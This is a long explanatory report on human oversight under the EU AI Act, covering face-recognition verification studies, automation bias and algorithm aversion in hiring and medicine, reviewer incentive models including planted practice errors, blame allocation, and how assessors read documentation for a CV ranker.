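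They grouped the false matches by how strict a setting it would take to reject them. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the least strict group and about 21% in the strictest, because a strict setting filters out the obvious errors and leaves the lookalikes. Strict settings are still worth using, because the false match rates in the two groups differ by a factor of 100, which far outweighs the increase in the volunteers' error rate. But a deployer cannot assume that reviewers who did well at a loose setting will do as well at a strict one.

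The choice of algorithm also affected how often volunteers accepted false matches. Edakoth and colleagues compared four products of similar technical accuracy and found that this rate varied almost twofold between them. A provider that tests only its algorithm, without human reviewers, will not detect this difference.

The volunteers recognised only 67% of the true matches. At that rate, two independent reviewers would both confirm only 45% of true matches, compared with 81% in the illustration. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult pairs, and the high share of different-person pairs may have encouraged people to answer "different". On the other hand, all the photos were of good quality, which CCTV images often are not.

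#### Trained staff and candidate lists

Many systems return a list of candidates, from which a person has to pick the right one or reject them all. The best-known test of trained staff on this task is dated because it used an algorithm from before deep learning transformed face recognition. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave participants a passport photo and eight candidates that the software had picked from more than a million Australian passport photos. Half of the lists included an older photo of the right person, and participants had 18 seconds for each list.

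| Group | People | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport staff who reviewed such lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% | 52.4% |

The ordinary passport staff had worked there for 8.2 years on average, yet did no better than untrained people. The examiners did much better, but there were only seven of them, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. The study could not show whether it came from training, talent or working alongside other specialists. The examiners chose the wrong person less often than the other groups, but were just as likely to miss the right one.

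An earlier study, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, also found no link between length of service and accuracy. One likely reason is that officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right. So a job title or ten years' experience is poor evidence of the competence that paragraph 5 requires. Individual scores in the 2015 test ranged from 20% to 85%, and White and colleagues recommend selecting staff by testing them on the task.

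*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Clothier and colleagues that newer software returns more confusing candidates. Examiners are then less likely to find the right person when that person is on the list, and less likely to reject the whole list when the person is not on it.

Larger databases have a similar effect. In an experiment by Argueta and colleagues, people memorised a face and then looked for it in a line-up of six photos. Some line-ups contained the closest lookalike from a database instead of the right person. Among participants who did not change their minds, 7% picked the lookalike when the database held 500 photos, 8% when it held 5,000 and 18% when it held 24,000. These percentages do not apply to reviewers, who can compare two photos side by side rather than relying on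 memory. But a larger database will also give a reviewer more convincing lookalikes.

### What the draft standard covers

DIN's table of contents for the draft standard, prEN 18229-3, lists five headings on remote biometric identification:

- **"Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs".** This fits the word "ensure" in paragraph 5, and suggests that the software itself must block a match until people have reviewed it.
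- **"Review process and interface requirements".** The screen matters here, because it determines what each reviewer sees and in what order.
- **"Manual reviewer independence mechanisms".** Hiding the first verdict would be an obvious mechanism, but the heading does not show whether the draft requires it.
- **"Documentation requirements".** The Act already sets a minimum for logs. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, they must record when the system was used, which database it searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.
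- **"Manual reviewer competency requirements".** If the draft accepts attendance at a course as proof of competence, it will miss the differences that White and colleagues found.

A log that meets only Article 12's minimum requirements could name both people without showing whether the second had seen the first's verdict. The club should also record each person's verdict, when they entered it, and what was on their screen.

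### The exemption for police, borders and asylum

The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force therefore needs a law to rely on and cannot exempt itself just because it is short of staff. The rest of Article 14 still applies. Paragraph 5 does not specify how a law should establish that the rule is disproportionate, or whether a law may exempt a whole field at once.

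#### The case for it

Recital 73 mentions only the "specificities" of these fields, but urgency is an obvious argument for exempting them. If a camera image from a railway station appears to match a kidnapped child, and the train leaves in four minutes, waiting for a second reviewer could mean losing the child. Requiring two confirmations also means missing more true matches, even when there is time for both.

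When police search recorded material, Article 26(10) also prohibits them from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of checking whether the person was somewhere else at the time. An alibi can be a better check than a second reviewer because it does not depend on the same two photos.

#### The case against it

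The exemption covers fields in which a false match can deprive someone of their liberty or their chance of asylum. Argueta and colleagues name nine people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a face recognition search and a witness's mistaken choice from a photo line-up. In the case of one of them, Robert Williams, the software searched about 49 million photos and returned 243 candidates, and an examiner chose the ninth. A witness then also picked Williams, but from a line-up that included him because of the software match. The case supports requiring independent checks, though it also shows that adding a second person does not guarantee a correct match.

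Delay is a weaker objection to two-person verification than it seems, because both reviewers can work at the same time. The second reviewer can also belong to another organisation, so a small police station could share an on-call reviewer with others.

The other safeguards also have gaps. Article 26(10) deals with law enforcement, so it does not generally protect an asylum seeker whose application depends on a match. It restricts decisions with an adverse legal effect, whereas Article 14(5) covers any "action or decision", which could include stopping somebody for questions. Police need authorisation for a targeted search for a suspect, but the draft guidelines do not require it for the initial identification of a potential suspect, when a lookalike's name can first enter an investigation.

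The European Commission acknowledges on its *Migration, asylum and border control management* page that people in these situations are often particularly vulnerable, which makes accuracy especially important. During negotiations on the Act, the digital rights group CDT Europe urged legislators to reject all exemptions that would affect groups such as migrants and refugees, Biometric Update reported.

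Urgency justifies a narrower exemption from two-person verification than the one the Act permits. A national law could let one officer hold a train or approach a child, but still require a second, independent confirmation before anyone makes an arrest or refuses an asylum application. Arrests and refusals can usually wait the few minutes a second comparison takes.

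## How overseers fail, and what training and working conditions change

Some overseers accept bad advice from an AI system (automation bias), while others reject good advice (algorithm aversion). A remedy for one can make the other worse. For example, a recruiter who learns to distrust the CV ranker may correct more of its mistakes but also wrongly change more of its good rankings. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of how people use AI must count the correct outputs they leave alone as well as the errors they catch.

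### The Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending

The experiment closest to the CV ranker case comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals in Italy and Germany would correct discriminatory advice.

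The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, and then decided how much of a small loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. Both generic models, one for hiring and one for lending, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

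In the summer of 2023, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking each made twelve choices between two applicants. 460 of the participants worked without AI, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair model that relying on it would not.

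The professionals followed the generic models as much as the fair ones. Without AI, they had favoured women. That preference disappeared with a fair model, and with a generic model they favoured men. The generic models also biased their choices against Italians, while the fair models did not reduce bias by nationality. Since everyone with a generic model received the warning, the experiment cannot show what would have happened without it. But the results give providers little reason to expect that displaying a notice will counter automation bias.

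Yet the professionals often did not follow the models. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, not much above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either kind of model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

An assessor who saw in the log that recruiters often departed from the system's advice could easily mistake this for vigilance and independent judgment. In this experiment, recruiters departed from the advice in about 45% of cases, but the discriminatory models still shifted their choices against women because the departures were not aimed at the models' bias.

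The task was artificial, since no real applicant lost a job and the "wage" was worth about 4.30 euros. The professionals were also paid for picking good performers but not for being fair. In the researchers' own checks, the generic hiring model was right 91.3% of the time and the fair one 84.5%, so accepting the biased advice could earn them more. This incentive is fairly realistic, because employers reward results too. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

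### When people follow wrong advice, and when they catch it

Experiments with doctors show automation bias more clearly, although the three described here, from 2021 and 2023, tested older systems. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a survey of false assumptions about oversight, describes one of these experiments, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, however experienced they were.

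In the second, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this is a share of the errors, not of the scans, the clinicians could still have made fewer errors overall with the AI than without it.

People do sometimes catch a system's errors. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece published in The Parliament Magazine while legislators were still debating the Act, mentions child-welfare professionals who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. They may have been well placed to do so, since people who work with families often know things that no score includes. The volunteers in the face-matching experiment by Edakoth and colleagues also rejected most false matches, but they had not seen the algorithm's output,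 whereas the radiologists had seen a suggestion. The tasks are too different for a proper comparison, but the contrast is consistent with the case for blind review.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), they found that the combination did worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did worse in decision tasks and where the AI was better than the people, but it gained where the AI was not better.

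The systems in those studies are now out of date, but the pattern suggests that reviewers may lower average accuracy as systems improve, which is awkward for human oversight. Article 14, though, is mainly about preventing harm rather than average accuracy. A doctor who wrongly adjusts a few harmless insulin doses but stops one fatal overdose makes the patient safer, even if the pump's doses become less accurate on average. Employers have to find out whether their own overseers achieve this.

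### Green's critique and the reply to it

Ben Green, an American scholar who studies how governments use algorithms, drew a harsher conclusion in 2022. In the passages that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green argues that policies requiring human oversight rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can do it. If they can't, the policy does more harm than having no such policy. An agency can adopt a flawed system on the grounds that somebody will check it, and when the system harms someone, the agency can blame the person assigned to check it. Without the promise of oversight, the agency would have had to defend the system.

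Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then be able to examine that justification before the agency goes ahead.

The usual reply is that bad oversight is a design fault, which the people responsible can fix. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) takes this view, saying that effectiveness "depends significantly on how it is designed and implemented in practice". A clerk with two minutes per file and no access to the family's documents will miss errors, but we can infer very little from that about how a clerk with six minutes and the documents would perform.

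Some cases in the EDPS's 2025 paper help to judge between the two positions. The EDPS chose them to illustrate failure, so they cannot show how common failure is.

| False assumption | Case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers have the authority to disagree | Polish job centres, 2014–2019. Advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups | Workloads were excessive and training was poor. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides |
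| Overseers want to protect the people affected | Robodebt, Australia, 2016–2019. Staff were meant to review automated debt notices | Targets rewarded the number of notices, and many staff processed them without proper review |
| Experts will make up for a weak system | IBM Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments | Some recommendations were unsafe. Many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge them |
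| A person can take over at any moment | Uber's self-driving test car, Arizona, 2018 | The safety driver was watching television when the car killed a pedestrian. Uber's system did too little to keep the driver attentive |

The reply works well for the first two cases. The job centres could have lifted the ban on overrides, and the Australian government could have dropped its targets. It works less well for Watson, where the main fault was in the product, and giving the doctors more time would have left them correcting its errors. It works even less well for the Uber case, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. The EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that companies install automation because it outperforms the operator and then ask the operator to check it.

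The Joint Research Centre's experiment also counts against the more optimistic version of the reply. The professionals were free to disagree, could see how each characteristic affected the grade, and had been warned, but the biased advice still influenced them.

On balance, Green is right that deployers should have to prove their human oversight works, and the reply is right that they will sometimes succeed. If the aid office cannot show that its clerks catch a reasonable share of the system's errors, it should judge the system as though nobody were checking it and ask whether it would still use it. The EDPS similarly recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is deciding by itself.

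### What a deployer can change

A deployer usually cannot alter the software, but it chooses the overseers and sets their working conditions. The evidence for the usual remedies is uneven, and much of it comes from laboratory experiments and accounts of failures.

#### Selection and training

There is fairly good evidence that experience alone does not protect people from wrong advice. The mammogram study found this for radiologists, and the passport officers in the face-matching tests did no better after years in the job. There is much less evidence about who makes a good overseer. The EDPS argues that some systems need an overseer with real expertise, such as a radiologist for MRI scans. This is a sensible argument, but it is not a research finding. As with face matching, the safest way to choose overseers is to test them on the task itself, using cases the system got wrong as well as cases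 it got right.

The choice of overseers also affects which biases influence decisions. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Germans preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones, and such preferences influenced their choices with or without AI. An employer that lets only people from one background check its rankings may replace the software's bias with theirs.

Training should include examples of the system failing. The EDPS recommends this and cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. This is moderate support at best, because a reduction during or shortly after training may not last through a year of mostly correct outputs. However, researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine ran an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked and using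 it for several rounds.

Overseers may fail partly because they lack feedback. A recruiter who rejects a good applicant on the ranker's advice will probably never hear of that person again. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. This recommendation addresses what the professionals asked for, but the experiment did not test it.

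#### Enough time, and a reason to use it

Few people doubt that overseers need enough time, and the aid office calculation showed how quickly a high caseload uses it up. Direct evidence is limited, however. The EDPS cites a 2017 aviation paper for the claim that time pressure can worsen automation bias, and a 2025 face-matching study by Hua, Hancock and Carragher found that time pressure increases reliance on automation. Neither paper shows how many minutes a clerk needs for an application.

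More time does not guarantee more checking, because checking is work. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the case alone, at some cost in effort. A rational person who trusts the AI will do the work only if

*(own accuracy − AI's accuracy) × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of the effort.*

Suppose a clerk is right 95% of the time and the system 90%, and that the reward and the penalty are both 1. The clerk's own judgement is then worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 more per case. If the effort of working out the case equals 0.20, the clerk accepts the system's answer, even though the clerk's own judgement is more accurate. This can happen without any psychological bias. Clerks also have professional pride and care about the families, which could be counted as part of the reward, but an office that relies on pride alone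 is taking a risk.

The problem grows as systems improve. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes research on this "human-AI contracting paradox." When errors are rare, reviewers spend nearly all their effort on outputs that were already correct, so keeping them vigilant becomes increasingly expensive. A manager might then rationally give up on human review, delay adopting the better system, or even prefer a less reliable one because it keeps reviewers alert.

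#### Authority to disagree without penalty

The case for protecting people who override a system rests on well-documented failures and on interviews. The Polish advisers were formally allowed to override the system, but their managers took that power away. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were unwilling to challenge their organisation's guidelines. The EDPS adds that people may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. None of this evidence comes from a trial comparing offices with and without such protection, so the size of the effect is unknown. But the argument is strong, because the power to override a system is useless if the overseer is too afraid to use it.

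Penalties for disagreement can be small and unintended. Suppose the aid system lets a clerk approve a proposal with one click but requires a written reason for every change, which takes three minutes. A clerk who corrects ten files in a day loses half an hour, enough time to review five more files, and falls behind colleagues who correct nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a simple remedy, which is to require a documented reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. This slows everyone down, so in a busy office it may be more realistic to ask for reasons in a random sample of approvals and to count time spent on corrections as productive work.

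#### Explanations

Researchers have tested explanations more directly than most other remedies, and the results are mixed. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* summarises a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations did not make the human-AI team more accurate than showing only the AI's answer and its confidence.

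The EDPS describes another 2021 study, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. The clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. However, the EDPS also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is difficult, the explanation is simple, and people have something to gain from being right.

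These results may differ because some explanations make an error easier to find, while others only make the answer sound more convincing. "We propose 180 euros because of the family's income" gives the clerk nothing specific to check against the file. "We propose 180 euros, based on a monthly income of 2,100 euros and no disability supplement" lets the clerk look at the file and see that there is a supplement. This reading is plausible, but the studies did not test it.

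#### Deliberate practice errors

AESIA's guide recommends a "forced error" mode, together with training, as its main measure against automation bias. In this mode, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, such as an insulin dose that does not suit the patient's blood values. The doctor has to notice the error, mark it and enter the right dose. The provider builds the function, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and in later training. AESIA allows it only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real mistake.

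The guide cites no evidence that the method works. The best-known precedent, which the EDPS describes, is Threat Image Projection at security checkpoints. The software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable moments and tells screeners immediately whether they caught them. The EDPS believes this keeps screeners alert, but gives no figures. Screeners also have an advantage over most overseers because they know what they are looking for.

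A stronger theoretical argument for planted errors comes from economics. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if an employer pays reviewers based only on the accuracy of their results, the pay needed to keep them working grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. Random spot checks do not solve the problem, because they will find hardly any errors either. The paper proposes planting errors in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects.

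Their simplest example shows why this helps. A reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the share of AI errors they catch, and the effort costs them *e*²/2. If the AI errs with probability *p* and the employer pays *R* for each correct result, effort raises the reviewer's pay only when the AI is wrong, so their best choice is *e* = *pR*. If the employer instead plants errors in a share *ρ* of the tasks and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus *b* for each planted error caught, the best choice is *e* = *ρb*, which doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. The table shows the payments needed for reviewers to catch half the errors, with planted errors in 5% of tasks.

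| AI's error rate | Pay needed per correct result | Bonus needed per planted error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 10 |

The employer rarely pays the bonus, so its average cost per task is low. If errors are planted in 5% of tasks and overseers catch half of them, a bonus of 10 costs an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per task.

The model assumes that reviewers respond rationally to money, know how many errors to expect, and cannot tell planted errors from real ones. It was designed with work such as data labelling in mind, and a public office may not be allowed to pay its clerks bonuses. It also leaves out overcorrection. A clerk who earns a bonus for catching each planted error and loses nothing for changing a correct amount has a reason to change too many amounts, so the office would also have to count changes to correct ones.

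Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of planted errors. The employer can alter correct outputs, which is easy but may produce errors unlike the system's own. It can also reuse real errors that staff have corrected in the past. These look natural, but because somebody noticed each of them, they give a clerk no practice with the kind that everyone misses.

AESIA's version teaches clerks what errors look like and shows who needs more training. But it gives clerks no extra reason to stay alert in live work, because they know that all the planted errors are in the test environment. To give them one without putting a real family at risk, the office could add an invented family's application to the ordinary queue and have the software delete it before payment.

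### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, the blame often falls on a person who had little control over it, such as an overseer who missed an error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person who absorbs the blame similarly protects the system and the organisation behind it.

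*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to the Uber crash and to Chernobyl, where the plant's operators took much of the blame for a disaster with wider causes. It also quotes Elish's point that if an autopilot did not malfunction in any way that its certification recognises, only the pilot is left to blame. The same reasoning can apply to AI systems. A ranker that marks down career breaks is working as its developers trained it, so an investigator who looks only for a breakdown will find none and blame the recruiter. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) similarly says that users who have to supervise AI agents without the authority or resources to do it risk becoming "liability sponges".

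Overseers can still be at fault under this concept. Uber's driver was watching a television show, and the American accident investigators criticised both the driver's distraction and the company's arrangements. Whether an overseer is to blame depends on what they could realistically have done, in line with the account of moral responsibility that Sterz and colleagues adopt.

People who oversee a system may not divide responsibility that way. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 participants monitor a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations. Depending on the group, an AI left them all six possible actions or narrowed the choice to four, two or one. The groups did not differ in how responsible they held the AI and its developer, even when participants had only one option. The study used a simulation and measured participants' opinions, which a court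 need not share. But if real overseers think the same way, they are unlikely to protest when a system's design leaves them responsible without a choice.

#### Do penalties on overseers weaken oversight?

Economic models of liability only partly support the common claim that punishing overseers makes them worse at the job. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who can use an AI's recommendation and can check it at a cost. Having to pay for any harm gives the expert a good reason to check, but the developer, who no longer pays for errors, then has less reason to make the system accurate. In the model, it is better to make the expert liable only where checking is critical, and liability should shift to the developer once the technology is accurate enough. The model also shows a possible drawback of training,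 since the developer may respond to better supervision by making the AI less accurate.

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) comes closer to the popular claim. In its model, holding the user fully liable is best as long as the user judges the AI's accuracy correctly. If the user overrates it, shifting some liability to the manufacturer can lead the user to put *more* effort into judging the case, because the shift changes how accurate the manufacturer makes the AI.

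Bauer's 2026 model deals with a different kind of penalty, one that a firm promises to pay its clients. In this model, oversight suffers when the penalty is too low. The firm sells AI-produced work with a human back-up, but clients cannot see if the back-up is real, so the firm offers to pay if the work fails. For example, if a failure costs the client 100,000 euros but the client can prove it in only 60% of cases, the firm would have to promise about 167,000 euros per proven failure to cover the average loss. If courts enforce no more than the actual loss, the promise convinces no one, and firms stop maintaining a back-up that no client will pay extra for. The model depends on courts accepting human back-up as an interest that justifies a higher penalty, and Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, knows of no judgment that has done so.

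None of the three models describes a clerk or a recruiter. The expert in the model by De Chiara and colleagues decides whether to use the AI at all and gains from using it, while an employee works with whatever the employer has bought. A penalty can make people check more carefully only if they are able to check. If the clerk has 2.1 minutes per file, a fine for missed errors does not give the clerk more time. It may lead the clerk to reject anything unusual, hide mistakes that the office could have learned from, or look for another job. These effects are plausible, but the models do not establish them.

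The EDPS recommends looking for the root cause before assigning blame. When a controller misses a critical alert, it would ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage and why the procedures gave so little guidance. In the aid office, the manager would first check what was on the clerk's screen, how many files the clerk had that day, and what had happened to the last person who overrode the system. If a careful colleague in the same position would have missed the error too, disciplining the clerk won't protect the next family from it.

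## What assessors check in documents and records

An assessor checking whether the recruiter can oversee the CV ranker usually starts with the documents, because they are easy to examine and the provider has to write most of them before selling the system. They can show that the provider noticed a risk and built something to deal with it, and that the employer gave someone the time and authority to act. They are much less useful for showing whether that person catches errors.

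### Who assesses, and when

The provider of the CV ranker assesses its own product. For most Annex III uses, the Act prescribes this procedure, called internal control and set out in Annex VI. The provider's staff check that its quality management system complies with the Act. They examine the technical documentation to see whether the ranker meets the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight. They also check that the documentation matches how the company designed the ranker and plans to monitor it. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, with no outside review required beforehand.

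Some other systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| CV ranker, aid system and most other Annex III uses | The provider's own staff (Annex VI) |
| Stadium face search and other biometric systems in Annex III | The provider's own staff if it has fully applied harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body (Annex VII) |
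| Insulin pump and other Annex I products | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

Because no harmonised standard on oversight exists yet, the provider of the face search would need a notified body if the rules applied today.

The employer does not go through a conformity assessment, so nobody outside the company checks its staffing or training before the recruiter starts using the ranker. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products after sale, are responsible for checking these afterwards. Under Article 74, they can demand the provider's documentation and its training and testing data, as well as the source code if other ways of checking have proved insufficient. If they find that a system presents a risk and breaches the Act, they can order it corrected, withdrawn or recalled, normally within 15 working days.

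A rejected applicant can prompt such a check, because Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the market surveillance authority. Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the authority to organise a technical test if the documents are not enough to show whether a system has infringed those rights.

A provider that breaches Article 14, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a small provider with a turnover of 20 million euros faces at most 600,000 euros. Giving an authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a separate maximum of 7.5 million euros or 1% of turnover, which should deter anyone from filling gaps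 in the file afterwards. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies, so the aid office may face no fine.

### What a harmonised standard adds

If a provider has the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, an authority that considers its measures inadequate has to show why. Otherwise, the provider has to argue from the wording of Article 14 that they are good enough. An authority can still challenge a system that has the presumption, since Article 79 lists shortcomings in a harmonised standard among the possible reasons for non-compliance.

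EN 18286 on quality management, the only AI Act standard cited so far, is useful to an assessor although it is not specifically about oversight. According to the sample of the draft in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it has clauses on staff competence, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The draft defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation both carries out its planned activities and achieves the planned results. By that definition, a provider could not call its oversight measures effective merely because it had built all of them.

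The presumption gives the people who write the standards a lot of influence. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a non-governmental organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting, and that the public could not see who sat on the responsible committee of CEN and CENELEC or read its agendas and minutes.

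In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission said seven of its officials followed the committee's work as observers, and it would review each finished standard before citing it. But it said it could not interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard complied with the law. For human oversight, "technical content" can include important choices, such as how much risk a provider may leave to the deployer's staff.

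Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She also found that it was working to involve civil society more, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and made several suggestions.

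It is not yet settled whether the committee's papers must be disclosed. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, Anjinho pointed out that the CJEU had recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but had not decided whether the same applied to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. This does not affect the presumption, but if the oversight standard turns out to be lenient, outsiders may struggle to find out who argued for that.

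### Reading the file for the CV ranker

The provider holds most of the documents on oversight, but the employer holds the records on training and assignment. The provider's assessors therefore do not normally see how its customers prepare their recruiters, and a market surveillance authority has to read both the provider's and the employer's files to assess oversight fully. The sample entries below are invented.

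#### Risk assessment

An uninformative entry might read: "Risk: bias. Severity: medium. Mitigation: human oversight." The provider could paste this into the file of any other AI product.

An adequate entry might read: "In tests on 2,000 CVs, applicants with a career break of over a year scored 9 points lower than otherwise similar applicants. Retraining reduced the gap to 4 points, which still puts about one in thirty of these applicants below the cut-off. The recruiter therefore reads every application that shows a career break and falls just below the cut-off." The assessor can see the fault, the attempt to fix it, the remaining risk and the measure against it. They can also ask whether more retraining would have closed the gap, since the provider must first reduce risks through design.

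#### The oversight assessment in Annex IV

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14, including technical measures to help deployers interpret the system's output. Since point 3 also covers the measures themselves, point 2(e) is best read as requiring the provider to explain why it chose them.

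The entry "A qualified recruiter reviews all outputs and can override them at any time" is therefore inadequate, even if it is true. An adequate entry gives reasons: "An alert cannot flag unrecognised diplomas, because the software does not detect that it has missed them. So the screen shows the original CV next to the data the software extracted from it. We removed the option to confirm rejections in bulk because recruiters in our trial used it without opening the applications."

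A recent checklist helps to show where such an assessment might have gaps. In Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, academic researchers and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo divide AI-assisted recruitment into five stages:

1. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions.
2. It converts this information into a numerical form that it can compare.
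3. It scores how well each applicant matches the job.
4. It ranks the applicants and produces a shortlist.
5. HR professionals make the final decision.

A recruiter who sees only the shortlist may mistake an error from the first stage for a weak candidate. The assessor can ask, for each stage, what the recruiter would see if it failed.

How well a provider can explain a score depends on the technique behind it. If the ranker counts matching keywords, the screen can list them. If a large language model from another company produces the score, the provider may not know why an applicant got 41 points. Punzi and colleagues warn that providers in this position may lack the information to demonstrate compliance, although they remain responsible for the finished system. In an adequate entry, the provider would state what the supplier has not disclosed and report the results of its own tests. An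 assessor learns nothing about oversight from an entry such as "The system uses a state-of-the-art language model."

AESIA notes that small companies may submit their technical documentation in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The provider still needs an explanation, though it may be shorter in this form.

#### Instructions for use

The instruction "Users should review the results carefully" is too vague to follow. A better instruction is "Read the whole application before confirming a rejection. This takes about 4 minutes, so 600 applications take 40 hours. The score measures how closely the CV matches the advertisement and does not predict job performance."

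The assessor should compare the instructions with the rest of the file and with the provider's advertising. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's promotional and sales materials as well as its instructions. If the provider advertises "a finished shortlist in one hour" but the instructions require 40 hours of reading, the two conflict, and customers probably bought the system expecting the one-hour shortlist.

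#### Interface evidence

Adequate evidence of an override comes from the version on sale and shows what happens after someone uses it. A mock-up of a screen with an "override" button doesn't show that the button works. A dated recording could show a recruiter moving an applicant up the list, the rejection email disappearing from the queue, and the applicant appearing on the hiring manager's list. It should also show what the recruiter sees before deciding, because a screen that displays the score in large red figures and puts the CV two clicks away encourages over-reliance.

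If possible, the assessor should press the button instead of watching a recording. This takes a few minutes and would expose the fault where the software sends rejections at midnight based on the original ranking.

#### Training and assignment records

An adequate record gives the name of the recruiter who oversees the candidate-ranking system, the version they trained on, and their results on practice cases. It also states that they may reverse a rejection without asking a manager, how many hours a week they have for this work, and who replaces them during holidays. A certificate stating that the whole HR department attended a 45-minute webinar on AI is not enough. AESIA recommends that employers evaluate whether people have absorbed their training, and the practice results would be evidence of that.

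These records are most useful when the assessor checks them against other documents. If the recruiter was on holiday in August but their account confirmed 300 rejections that month, somebody else was using it. If the employer started using the ranker in January but didn't train the recruiter until April, it had no competent overseer for the first three months.

### What checklists catch and miss

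Checklists make it harder for a provider to forget something. Punzi and colleagues turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into guiding questions meant to collect evidence of compliance and make developers consider whether their design is adequate. This should help lawyers and engineers who would otherwise read the same article differently. But the researchers leave empirical and quantitative evaluation of the checklist to future work, so there is no evidence yet that using it improves oversight.

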